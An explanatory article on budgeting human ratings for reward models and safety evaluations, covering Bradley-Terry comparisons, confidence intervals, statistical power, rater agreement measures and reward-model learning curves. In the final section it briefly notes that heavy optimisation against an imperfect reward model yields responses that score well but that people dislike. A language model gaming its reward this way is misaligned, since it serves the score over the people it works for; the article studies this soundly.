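# How many human ratings a reward model or a safety evaluation needs

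## What raters are asked to do, and the three questions a budget must answer

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge what those systems write. Most of the systems are language models, programs such as ChatGPT that answer a written request (the prompt) with text. Some of the judgements become training data for a reward model, a second program that gives any response a numerical score in place of the human judges. Others go into a safety evaluation, which measures how often a system does something it should not.

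Raters are the people who judge, whether they are crowd workers, trained contractors or doctors. An item is the thing a rater judges, and a judgement is one rater's recorded verdict on one item. A judgement used as training data is usually called a label. A developer who asks how many judgements to buy may be asking any of three questions, and each requires a different calculation.

### A comparison and a rule check

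In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert gives a typical item for a reward model. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Response B vaguely mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". A rater reads both and picks A.

That verdict is a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. It records which is better, but not whether either is good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that a model can learn from the label even when both responses are wrong. Developers collect comparisons because judging responses is much easier than writing them. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers could pick a favourite, but far fewer could write a better one.

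Real items are longer than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA. The conversation before the two responses averages 2,638 characters and each response averages 1,695, so a rater reads about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words of English. The rater then chooses among seven options. Six grade the preference, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and the seventh declares both responses invalid. The rater then writes one or two sentences justifying the choice. Raters could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use language models. They needed a relevant degree for science items and work experience in software for code items.

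A rule check looks different. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built for research. One of them was "Do not offer financial advice", with an exception for general questions about investment. Suppose a user asks about index funds, and the reply explains what an index fund is and adds that now would be a good time to put some savings into one. The explanation is fine and the last clause breaks the rule. The rater sees one response and answers yes or no. (Sparrow's raters had a harder job than that. Each held a whole conversation designed to provoke a breach of one rule, then recorded whether the breach had happened.)

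The failure rate is the share of responses that break the rule, and it is always specific to a stated set of prompts. Sparrow broke its rules in 8% of conversations where people were trying to make it do so, but that figure does not estimate how often it would break them in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly warns that the error rates in its mental-health tests do not represent average traffic, because the company deliberately chose hard cases.

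### How comparisons become a reward model

A comparison is a choice between two texts and a reward model has to produce a number for one text, so something must connect them. The usual connection is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{a rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

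Say A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Under the formula, 73% of raters prefer A and 27% prefer B, and those who prefer B haven't necessarily made a mistake. A single label on a close pair is therefore weak evidence about which response deserves the higher score, and a reward model needs many such labels to average out the noise.

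To train the model, a developer takes an existing language model and replaces the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number. For each labelled pair, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, which raises the scores of responses that raters chose and lowers the others. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, applied this recipe to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with one pass through the human comparisons, and found that longer schedules gave worse results. Lambert notes that one pass is common practice because a reward model soon overfits to its comparisons. A developer with too few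 labels therefore probably cannot make up for the shortage by training on the same ones again.

Most of the detail in the seven-option scale is lost at this stage, since developers usually reduce both "slightly better" and "much better" to a chosen response and a rejected one. For Llama 2, Meta did use the strength of preference, adding a term that required a wider gap in score when the preference was stronger. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink at scale.

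The language model writes responses to new prompts, the finished reward model scores them in place of the raters, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A simpler method, rejection sampling, trains the language model on only the best-scoring responses.

More labels will not fix every fault in the scores. If raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can match those preferences, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) criticises the formula on this ground. Lambert objects more broadly that one number must cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with whatever the rating screen nudged people towards. He still regards the formula as a useful approximation, and it remains the standard choice. But if a reward model scores long answers higher because raters favoured them,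 another ten thousand labels of the same kind are unlikely to help.

### The rating budget

A rating budget is the number of items, N, times the number of judgements per item, K. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user who might be at risk of suicide. N is 90, K is 3, and the budget is 270 judgements. Each judgement took more work than a single score would, because it was a form with 30 entries on the chatbot's safety.

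For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, K ranged from 3 to 5, so the 40,476 published comparisons took between 121,428 and 202,380 judgements. The total collected was higher, because Wang and colleagues discarded every item that at least one rater had marked as having no valid response, and every item where the three closest verdicts were still far apart. They kept items whose average was a tie in the published dataset but left them out of reward-model training. A budget has to cover all the judgements a developer buys, which can be considerably more than the number left after filtering.

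Judgements are scarce for several reasons that compound. Someone has to read the whole item, and the responses that most need checking tend to be long. Many items need a programmer, a clinician or a fluent Korean speaker, and such people are few, expensive and busy with other work. Raters disagree, so one verdict per item may not be enough. They also tire, which limits how much useful work they can do in a day. Raising K by one means paying another person to read the same item, which multiplies the expense.

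### Three questions, three kinds of arithmetic

**How many labels does it take to learn a scoring function?** The developer wants a reward model that ranks new responses the way raters would. No formula gives the number of labels in advance, so the developer can hold some comparisons back from training, check how often the reward model picks the same winner as the raters, and see whether more labels still raise that rate. The model needs more labels when it must handle more varied prompts or when the labels are noisier.

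**How many judgements does it take to detect or estimate a failure rate?** Suppose raters check 200 responses, one judgement each, and find 10 failures. The observed rate is 5%, but another 200 responses from the same system would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, computed so that if the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives the usual formula, which is the observed average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a proportion $p$ among $N$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Here that is 1.54 percentage points, so the interval runs from 2.0% to 8.0%. With 800 responses and the same observed rate, it would run from 3.5% to 6.5%, so halving the interval's width takes four times as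 many judgements.

This recipe is an approximation that goes wrong in small tests. Bowyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* against using it with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if raters find no failures in 50 responses, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, even though 50 clean responses don't prove that the system never fails. The Wilson interval, which works better with small counts, gives 2.7% to 9.0% for the 10 failures in 200. That range extends further above 5% than below it, which a safety team would want to know.

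Both calculations also assume that the items are independent. Ten responses from one conversation are not ten separate pieces of evidence, and Anthropic found that accounting for such clusters could more than triple standard errors on popular benchmarks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) go further and estimate the difficulty of individual items.

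**How many judgements does it take to tell two systems apart?** If a second system fails on 6 responses out of 200, or 3%, it looks 2 points better than the first. But the 95% interval for the difference, calculated by the same rough method, runs from 1.8 points worse to 5.8 points better, so the test does not establish which system is safer. Power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size when the difference exists, and researchers commonly plan for 80%. If the true failure rates are 5% and 3%, a test with 200 separate prompts for each system, or 400 judgements in total, has a power of about 17% and would miss the difference about five times out of six.

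Giving both systems the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are hard for every system. If both systems fail on the same 4 of the 200 prompts, the interval in the example shrinks to between 0.8 points worse and 4.8 points better, without any more ratings. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's advice, Miller (2024) recommends this kind of paired analysis whenever someone compares two models, and gives a formula for calculating in advance how many questions are needed.

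| Question | What the number depends on | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a scoring function | Variety of prompts and responses; how close the pairs are in quality; how often raters agree | More labels stop improving the match with comparisons held back from training |
| Detecting or estimating a failure rate | How rare failures are; how often raters miss them or raise false alarms; how independent the items are | The confidence interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand |
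| Telling two systems apart | The smallest difference that matters; whether both systems face the same prompts; noise in the ratings | Power reaches the chosen level for that difference |

A large set of ratings collected for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another. The 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* cannot give a failure rate, since the better of two responses may still break a rule. Potentially unsafe prompts and responses were also filtered out before any rater saw them. OpenAI's clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult mental-health conversations and found that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o. That result compares two models on difficult prompts. In ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so 1,800 messages drawn at random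 would most likely contain none, and the clinicians would have had nothing relevant to judge.

Some reuse is possible. Glaese and colleagues used their rule checks both to measure how often Sparrow failed and to train a separate reward model to predict breaches. But the same conversations should not be used to both train and test the same system, because an item is no longer a fair test of a system that has trained on it.

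Even after a developer has picked the question, the number of ratings needed depends on the developer's choices and on facts about the items and raters. The developer chooses how narrow an interval to aim for, how small a difference to detect, and how much risk of missing that difference to accept. The facts, such as how rare the failures are and how often two raters agree, are unknown at the outset, and a small pilot is the cheapest way to get a first estimate of them.

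## Measuring agreement before buying in bulk

A pilot is a small batch of judgements that a developer buys before committing to the large one. It mainly provides an estimate of agreement, which is how often two raters give the same verdict on an item. Under a simple model of rater error, if agreement drops from 73% to 63%, the developer needs about 1.8 times as many judgements to get the same result.

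### Running the pilot

1. Draw items at random from the prompts and responses that the full job will cover. Hand-picked examples tend to be clearer than the rest, so agreement on them will be too high.
2. Give every item to at least two raters, who work separately and can't see each other's verdicts.
3. Show each rater some items twice, ideally days apart and with the two responses in the opposite order.
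4. Compute how often raters agree with each other, and how often each rater agrees with their own earlier verdict.
5. Go through the disagreements with the raters, ask for their reasons, and rewrite the instructions wherever two people read them differently.
6. Repeat with fresh items, since raters have already discussed the old ones. Stop when agreement stops rising.

OpenAI did much the same for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons, and OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Raters also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the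 post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. During the main job, most comparisons went to one rater, but OpenAI kept measuring agreement by drawing 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool.

Developers who buy ratings through a vendor often run the pilot as part of the contract. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a typical six-week delivery period, with the first weeks spent on calibration. He expects buyers to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

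Agreement is a proportion, so the formula for the standard error of a failure rate also applies to it. If two raters agree on 73 of 100 items, the 95% interval runs from 64% to 82%. With 300 items and the same agreement rate, it runs from 68% to 78%, which is narrow enough for a first budget. A third rater gives three pairs of verdicts per item, but 300 items still don't provide 900 independent comparisons, because the three pairs concern the same item.

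Repeat tests are often much smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use remembered information about them, ten participants judged a total of 75 comparisons again after three days. They chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The interval on that figure is roughly 57% to 79%, which is too narrow because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people. Participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much" better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly" better, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

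### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The agreement figures above are raw, meaning that they make no allowance for luck. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all comparisons, so 73% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

Here $a$ is raw agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

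The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. Suppose two raters check 200 responses against the rule on financial advice:

| | Rater 2: breaks the rule | Rater 2: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: breaks the rule** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Rater 1: acceptable** | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

They agree on 188 of the 200, or 94%. But each rater flags 5% of responses, so by chance alone they would both flag 0.25% and both pass 90.25%. That makes $c$ 90.5%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Easy passes account for nearly all the agreement. Of the 16 responses that either rater flagged, both flagged only 4. A third person who passed everything without reading would agree with Rater 1 on 95% of items, more often than Rater 2 does, and would have a kappa of zero. If about half of the responses had broken the rule, the same 12 disagreements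 would give a kappa of 0.88.

A low kappa can result from rare failures rather than poor raters, though. If half of the responses are failures, two raters who each catch 80% of real failures, wrongly flag 2% of acceptable responses, and make independent mistakes will agree 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. If 1% are failures, they will agree 96% of the time, but their kappa will fall to 0.22. Kappa therefore means little without the failure rate. It is also imprecise when there are few failures. A rough 95% interval for the 0.37 above runs from 0.02 to 0.71. To test the raters, a developer can add suspected failures to the pilot, as long as nobody uses that batch to estimate how often the system fails.

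Most real cases are less extreme. In *PragReST* (2026), three people judged whether a language model's reasoning contained each of five kinds of error. Pairs of them agreed on 83.8% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.628.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the table, the raters disagree on 6% of items. Two verdicts drawn at random from the pooled 400 would differ 9.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 6/9.5, or 0.37, the same as kappa to two decimals. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of raters, allows for items that some raters didn't see, and can count a small difference on a graded scale as less disagreement than a large one.

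Weighted kappa, the version of kappa for graded scales, usually penalizes a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. On NVIDIA's preference scale, which runs from −3 to 3, two raters who each call a different response "much better" are six steps apart, so the penalty is 36. If each calls a different response "slightly better", they are two steps apart and the penalty is 4. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset with about 1,000 raters, used weighted kappa because few raters had judged the same set of items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had similarly limited overlap between raters but used alpha. Agreement figures from different datasets therefore need careful comparison.

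### What disagreement costs

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability $e$. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 73% then corresponds to an error rate of about 16%, and 63% to about 25%.

Rater errors weaken any pattern in the labels. If the longer response is better in 55% of pairs, raters who never erred would pick it 55 times in 100, a lead of 10 points over the shorter one. With a 16% error rate, verdicts flip in both directions and the lead shrinks to 6.8 points. The random variation in the measured lead is about as large as before, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead as reliably takes (10/6.8)², or about 2.2, times as many labels.

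In general the lead shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$, so each label carries about $(1-2e)^2$ of the information in an error-free one. Multiplying out the square gives

$$(1-2e)^2 = 2a-1$$

so the developer can read the cost straight from the pilot. At 73% agreement the multiple is 1/0.46, or 2.2. At 63% it is 1/0.26, or 3.8. When each response wins half the time, chance agreement is 50% and unweighted kappa equals $2a-1$ exactly, so a kappa of 0.46 also means that a label is worth 46% of a perfect one.

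The agreement rate measured in a pilot is uncertain, so the multiple of ratings needed is uncertain too. If agreement is 73% in a pilot of 300 items, the result is consistent with a multiple from 1.8 to 2.8. With 100 items, the range is 1.6 to 3.5.

OpenAI's summarisation data allows a partial test of the formula. On comparisons with enough shared labels, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common verdict of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If raters and researchers all err independently and equally often, the 72% figure implies that each errs 17% of the time. The formula then predicts 78% agreement for three raters, which is close to the observed 77% and suggests that the raters' mistakes were mostly independent. But the data can't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference, because the counts would be the same if 17% of people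 honestly preferred the other summary.

The rule overstates the budget needed when raters disagree only because their preferences differ. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, raters split 73% to 27%, so two of them agree only 61% of the time even if neither makes a mistake. The rule would still multiply the budget by 4.7 to correct for errors.

Shared mistakes raise agreement while making the labels worse. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. When two raters are both fooled by the same link, their matching labels count as agreement.

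The multiple also varies with the item and the pattern. In OpenAI's data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest, which corresponds to multiples of 3.3 and 1.4. The calculation is exact only for patterns close to an even split. If the longer response were better in 90% of pairs, a 16% error rate would require about 4.3 times as many labels, although a pattern that strong needs few labels to begin with.

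A reward model trained on noisy labels can also pick winners fairly well if it has plenty of them. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the pairs in four public datasets. By the rule above, that should multiply the labels needed by about six, yet the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Guessing already scores 50%, though, and a model that peaked at 70% and kept 79% of that would score only 55%. The models still tended to score the better response higher, but the gaps between scores shrank, as the dilution argument would predict, and the predicted chance of the winner moved closer to 50%. So $2a-1$ is a reasonable guide to how much evidence a label carries, but it doesn't reliably predict how accurate the finished model will be.

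### Published agreement figures

The early agreement figures come from ratings of much weaker models than today's. OpenAI's summarisation raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves about as often, at 73% give or take 4 points. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI screened contractors for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for skill at spotting harmful output. The screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not guarantee higher agreement.

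Anthropic's figure of about 63% measures agreement between its own researchers and crowd workers. Bai and colleagues compared the two groups on about 320 items and suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. If researchers and crowd workers erred equally often, the multiple is 3.8. If the researchers never erred, the crowd workers were wrong 37% of the time and the multiple is nearly 15. Anthropic selected workers by how well they wrote rather than by agreement, hoping that varied data would make up for less checking. The largest reward model still scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons where people averaged 75%.

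Recent datasets report much higher numbers, largely because their makers measured agreement after cleaning the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement at each stage of cleaning. The process, much like the one later used for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept each item's three closest verdicts. It removed 10% of items for wide disagreement, and then 22% of the rest as ties. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the individual verdicts in HelpSteer2, including those NVIDIA had discarded, and those in MultiPref, which has four raters per comparison.

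| Dataset | Weighted kappa before cleaning | Weighted kappa after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.268 | – |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from scores | 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | 0.465 | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.843, then 0.878 without ties |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | 0.890 |

Keeping the closest verdicts raises agreement whether or not the raters are good. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them always match, so keeping the three closest would show perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues list the removal of outliers among the reasons for the 0.890, together with strict recruitment and quality control. A figure like 0.489 is the relevant one for planning a budget. Cleaning also left only 7,118 of roughly 10,000 items in *HelpSteer2-Preference* for training or validating a reward model.

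It isn't clear that filtering the ratings is worth it. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported that filtering generally made its reward models less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better than nothing, and excluding raters with poor agreement did not help.

### What disagreement means

Whether more labels will help depends on why the raters disagreed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, traces disagreement to the text, the task and the raters, and notes that these interact. For instance, an ambiguous sentence may divide raters by age or background.

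The traditional view is that raters disagree because someone made an error, such as skimming or missing a fact. If so, extra labels average the errors out, and the $2a-1$ calculation applies. The best support comes from OpenAI's summarisation researchers, who agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can reveal an overlooked detail, but it can also get one person to give way, so the rise to 95% is probably an upper limit on how much of the disagreement was error.

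Vague instructions produce disagreement that extra labels won't remove. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting, and new raters will split the same way. A repeat test can't detect this by itself, because each rater sticks to their own reading. Comparing its results with agreement between raters reveals more. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, raters would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated score fell within one point of the original, even with the responses in reverse order. Yet alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.61 for similarity of form. Within one point is a lenient test on such a short scale, but the pattern suggests that raters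 had stable but differing ideas of what counts as the same meaning. A developer who sees this pattern should rewrite the question before paying for more labels.

Other disagreements are differences of taste or value. Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. Three of the researchers read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and coded the causes, allowing several per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, someone had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and a rater could prefer either the 356-word response or the 53-word one without making a mistake. An unclear prompt played a part in about a fifth of the cases from each dataset, and outright errors appeared in 14%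 of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. The coding also required judgement, and the three researchers' kappa on it was just under 0.6.

If raters' preferences differ, more labels measure the split more precisely, but pooling them into one score hides it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects to this standard practice because pooling determines which of several valid views the reward model can learn. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ordinary reward models favoured one response on divisive pairs about as strongly as on pairs where raters agreed, even after training on every individual label. A developer who cares about the split should recruit raters who resemble the eventual users and keep each person's verdict. The alternative is to tell raters what to prefer, such as short answers. Agreement will probably rise, but the labels will then record the developer's policy rather than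 the raters' taste.

The most sceptical view is that some raters have no preference to report. Opinion surveys have long shown that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this finding to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They looked for people who had scored the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, and in 36% of cases in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0.

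Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of one group of inconsistent ratings as non-attitudes, their term for answers with no opinion behind them. They had selected the 44 cases in that group because the scores already conflicted, so the figure is weak evidence of how common non-attitudes are in general. They accept that prevalence is an open question, and that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response reflect stable preferences.

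Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content, so they argue that it isn't simply inattention. They also argue that a statistical model with a separate error rate for each rater would not absorb the noise, because the noise is skewed in one direction. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that 13-point gap may come from the scale itself, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

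If they are right, buying more labels on such items mostly measures the effect of the wording more precisely. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but leave open whether this would improve a reward model, and OpenAI's experience with filtering gives reason to doubt it. Removing items may be safer than removing raters. Every inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found on generic content such as greetings was a non-attitude, and a developer can leave greetings out of the main purchase without losing much.

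## How many comparisons a reward model needs

Developers have trained working reward models on 900 comparisons and on nearly three million. The rate at which raters agree in a pilot shows roughly how informative each label is, but the number of comparisons needed depends mostly on how wide a range of prompts and responses the model has to judge.

### Dataset sizes since 2017

The 900 comparisons come from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip, which took less than an hour in total. A reward model for a chatbot needs far more comparisons because it has to score recipes, legal advice and Python code rather than one movement by one robot.

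In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. They collected about 21,500 comparisons of the answers, trained their reward models on about 16,000 of them and kept the rest for evaluation. Other published datasets range from a few thousand comparisons to a few million.

| Year | Dataset | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Backflip experiment | About 900 comparisons of video clips |
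| 2020 | OpenAI's Reddit summaries | About 64,000 comparisons |
| 2021 | WebGPT | About 21,500 comparisons |
| 2022 | InstructGPT | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts |
| 2022 | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | About 162,000 comparisons |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | About 1.4 million comparisons collected by Meta, or 2.9 million with public datasets added |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 comparisons after cleaning |
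| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons after cleaning |

The counts are not directly comparable. A ranking of 4 responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of 9 contains 36, so the InstructGPT data hold between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But the pairs from one ranking share a prompt, a rater and most of their text. Anthropic's raters typically made about four comparisons per conversation, so the 162,000 comparisons cover only around 40,000 conversations. Bai and colleagues also left out every comparison in which the rater chose the weakest available preference, so the raters made more than 162,000 judgements.

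The sizes of the preference datasets used for current frontier models are not public. Shen and colleagues complained in 2024 that technical reports on the leading models stressed the quality of preference data but gave almost no details about the data. The table therefore shows the sizes that some developers once found sufficient, mostly for much weaker models.

### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a reward model's accuracy on held-back comparisons against the number of comparisons it trained on. The curve is often close to a straight line when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each doubling of the data adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons then adds about as much accuracy as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but costs ten times as much.

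Nakano and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training comparisons added about 1.8 points of accuracy. If that rate had continued beyond their 16,000 comparisons, the next point would have taken about 7,500 more, the second another 11,000, and the third another 16,000.

Anthropic fitted a formula to its helpfulness data in 2022:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

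Here $P$ is the number of parameters in the reward model and $D$ is the number of comparisons. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. Doubling the data adds 1.0 point if the logarithm is natural and 0.45 if it is base 10. The natural logarithm is more likely, since it is the usual convention in machine learning and gives a slope close to the 1.1 points per doubling that OpenAI had estimated for its summaries.

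For Anthropic's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the natural-log version of the formula gives 71.5% accuracy at 80,000 comparisons and 72.6% at 160,000. Raising accuracy by one percentage point from its level at 80,000 would take about 76,000 more comparisons under this version and about 290,000 more under the base-10 reading. Using the wrong logarithm would therefore make a developer's estimate of the extra comparisons needed wrong by a factor of nearly four.

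In both projects, more data helped more than a bigger reward model. Doubling the parameters added about 0.4 points for WebGPT and, by the formula, 0.5 points for Anthropic. But the gain from doubling the data varies too much between projects to use one project's figure for another. When Anthropic trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons instead of its own data, accuracy changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted. Shen and colleagues compared four public datasets and found the largest gains, 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, on a safety dataset called SafeRLHF. On all four, models with 7 billion parameters gained less from each doubling than smaller ones did. Meta still saw improvement at 2.9 million examples.

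Errors in the held-back labels also distort the curve. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the reward model's mistakes, and the model picks the truly better response with probability $q$. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{measured accuracy} = q(1-e) + (1-q)e = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

With 73% agreement between raters, $e$ is about 16%, and a perfect reward model would match only 84% of the labels. A model that matches 72% of them picks the better response about 82% of the time. Each measured point is worth about 1.5 points of true accuracy, so a developer who reads the curve at face value will undervalue more data. (This assumes, as before, that the disagreements are errors rather than differences in taste.)

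### The square-root-of-log law

Developers want a more accurate reward model only as a means to better responses. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much responses can improve for a given number of comparisons, $M$.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on how far training moves the language model from its starting point. This is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written here as $K_{\text{div}}$, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favours responses that the starting model would rarely have written. Developers limit the divergence because a reward model predicts raters' judgements imperfectly, and heavy optimisation produces responses that score well but people dislike. In experiments published in 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true quality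 first rose with the square root of the divergence and then fell.

Picking the best-scoring of $n$ sampled responses is a simple way to diverge from the original model. The conventional formula for the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 1.8 for 16 samples and 8.0 for 8,192.

Aouad and colleagues begin with a stripped-down model of the problem. Imagine a huge pool of possible responses, each with a true quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool suitable as answers. Raters compare $M$ pairs from the pool before anyone knows which prompt will come up. Then, however cleverly a developer uses the comparisons, the average improvement over the starting model is at most

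$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K_{\text{div}},\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The part with $M$ in it comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the rest of the pool, so no method can do better than picking the best of those $2pM$. The best draw from a bell curve improves slowly as the number of draws grows. On average, it is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

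The other part applies even to a developer who knows the true quality of every response. Picking the best of 16 responses produces a divergence of 1.8 nats, which limits the improvement to at most 1.9 standard deviations. A perfect judge would achieve 1.8 standard deviations.

No method can beat these limits, but Aouad and colleagues give a design that comes close. The developer takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and has raters compare every pair once. With 10,000 comparisons, that is 141 responses, each compared with the other 140. If the raters make no errors, their verdicts give a complete ranking, and the developer can pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. If the raters are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the developer ranks each response by the share of its 140 comparisons that it won, and most of the errors cancel. For large $M$ and $K_{\text{div}}$, the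 design comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit, with or without noise.

Without the constants, the law is that achievable improvement grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K_{\text{div}}\}}$$

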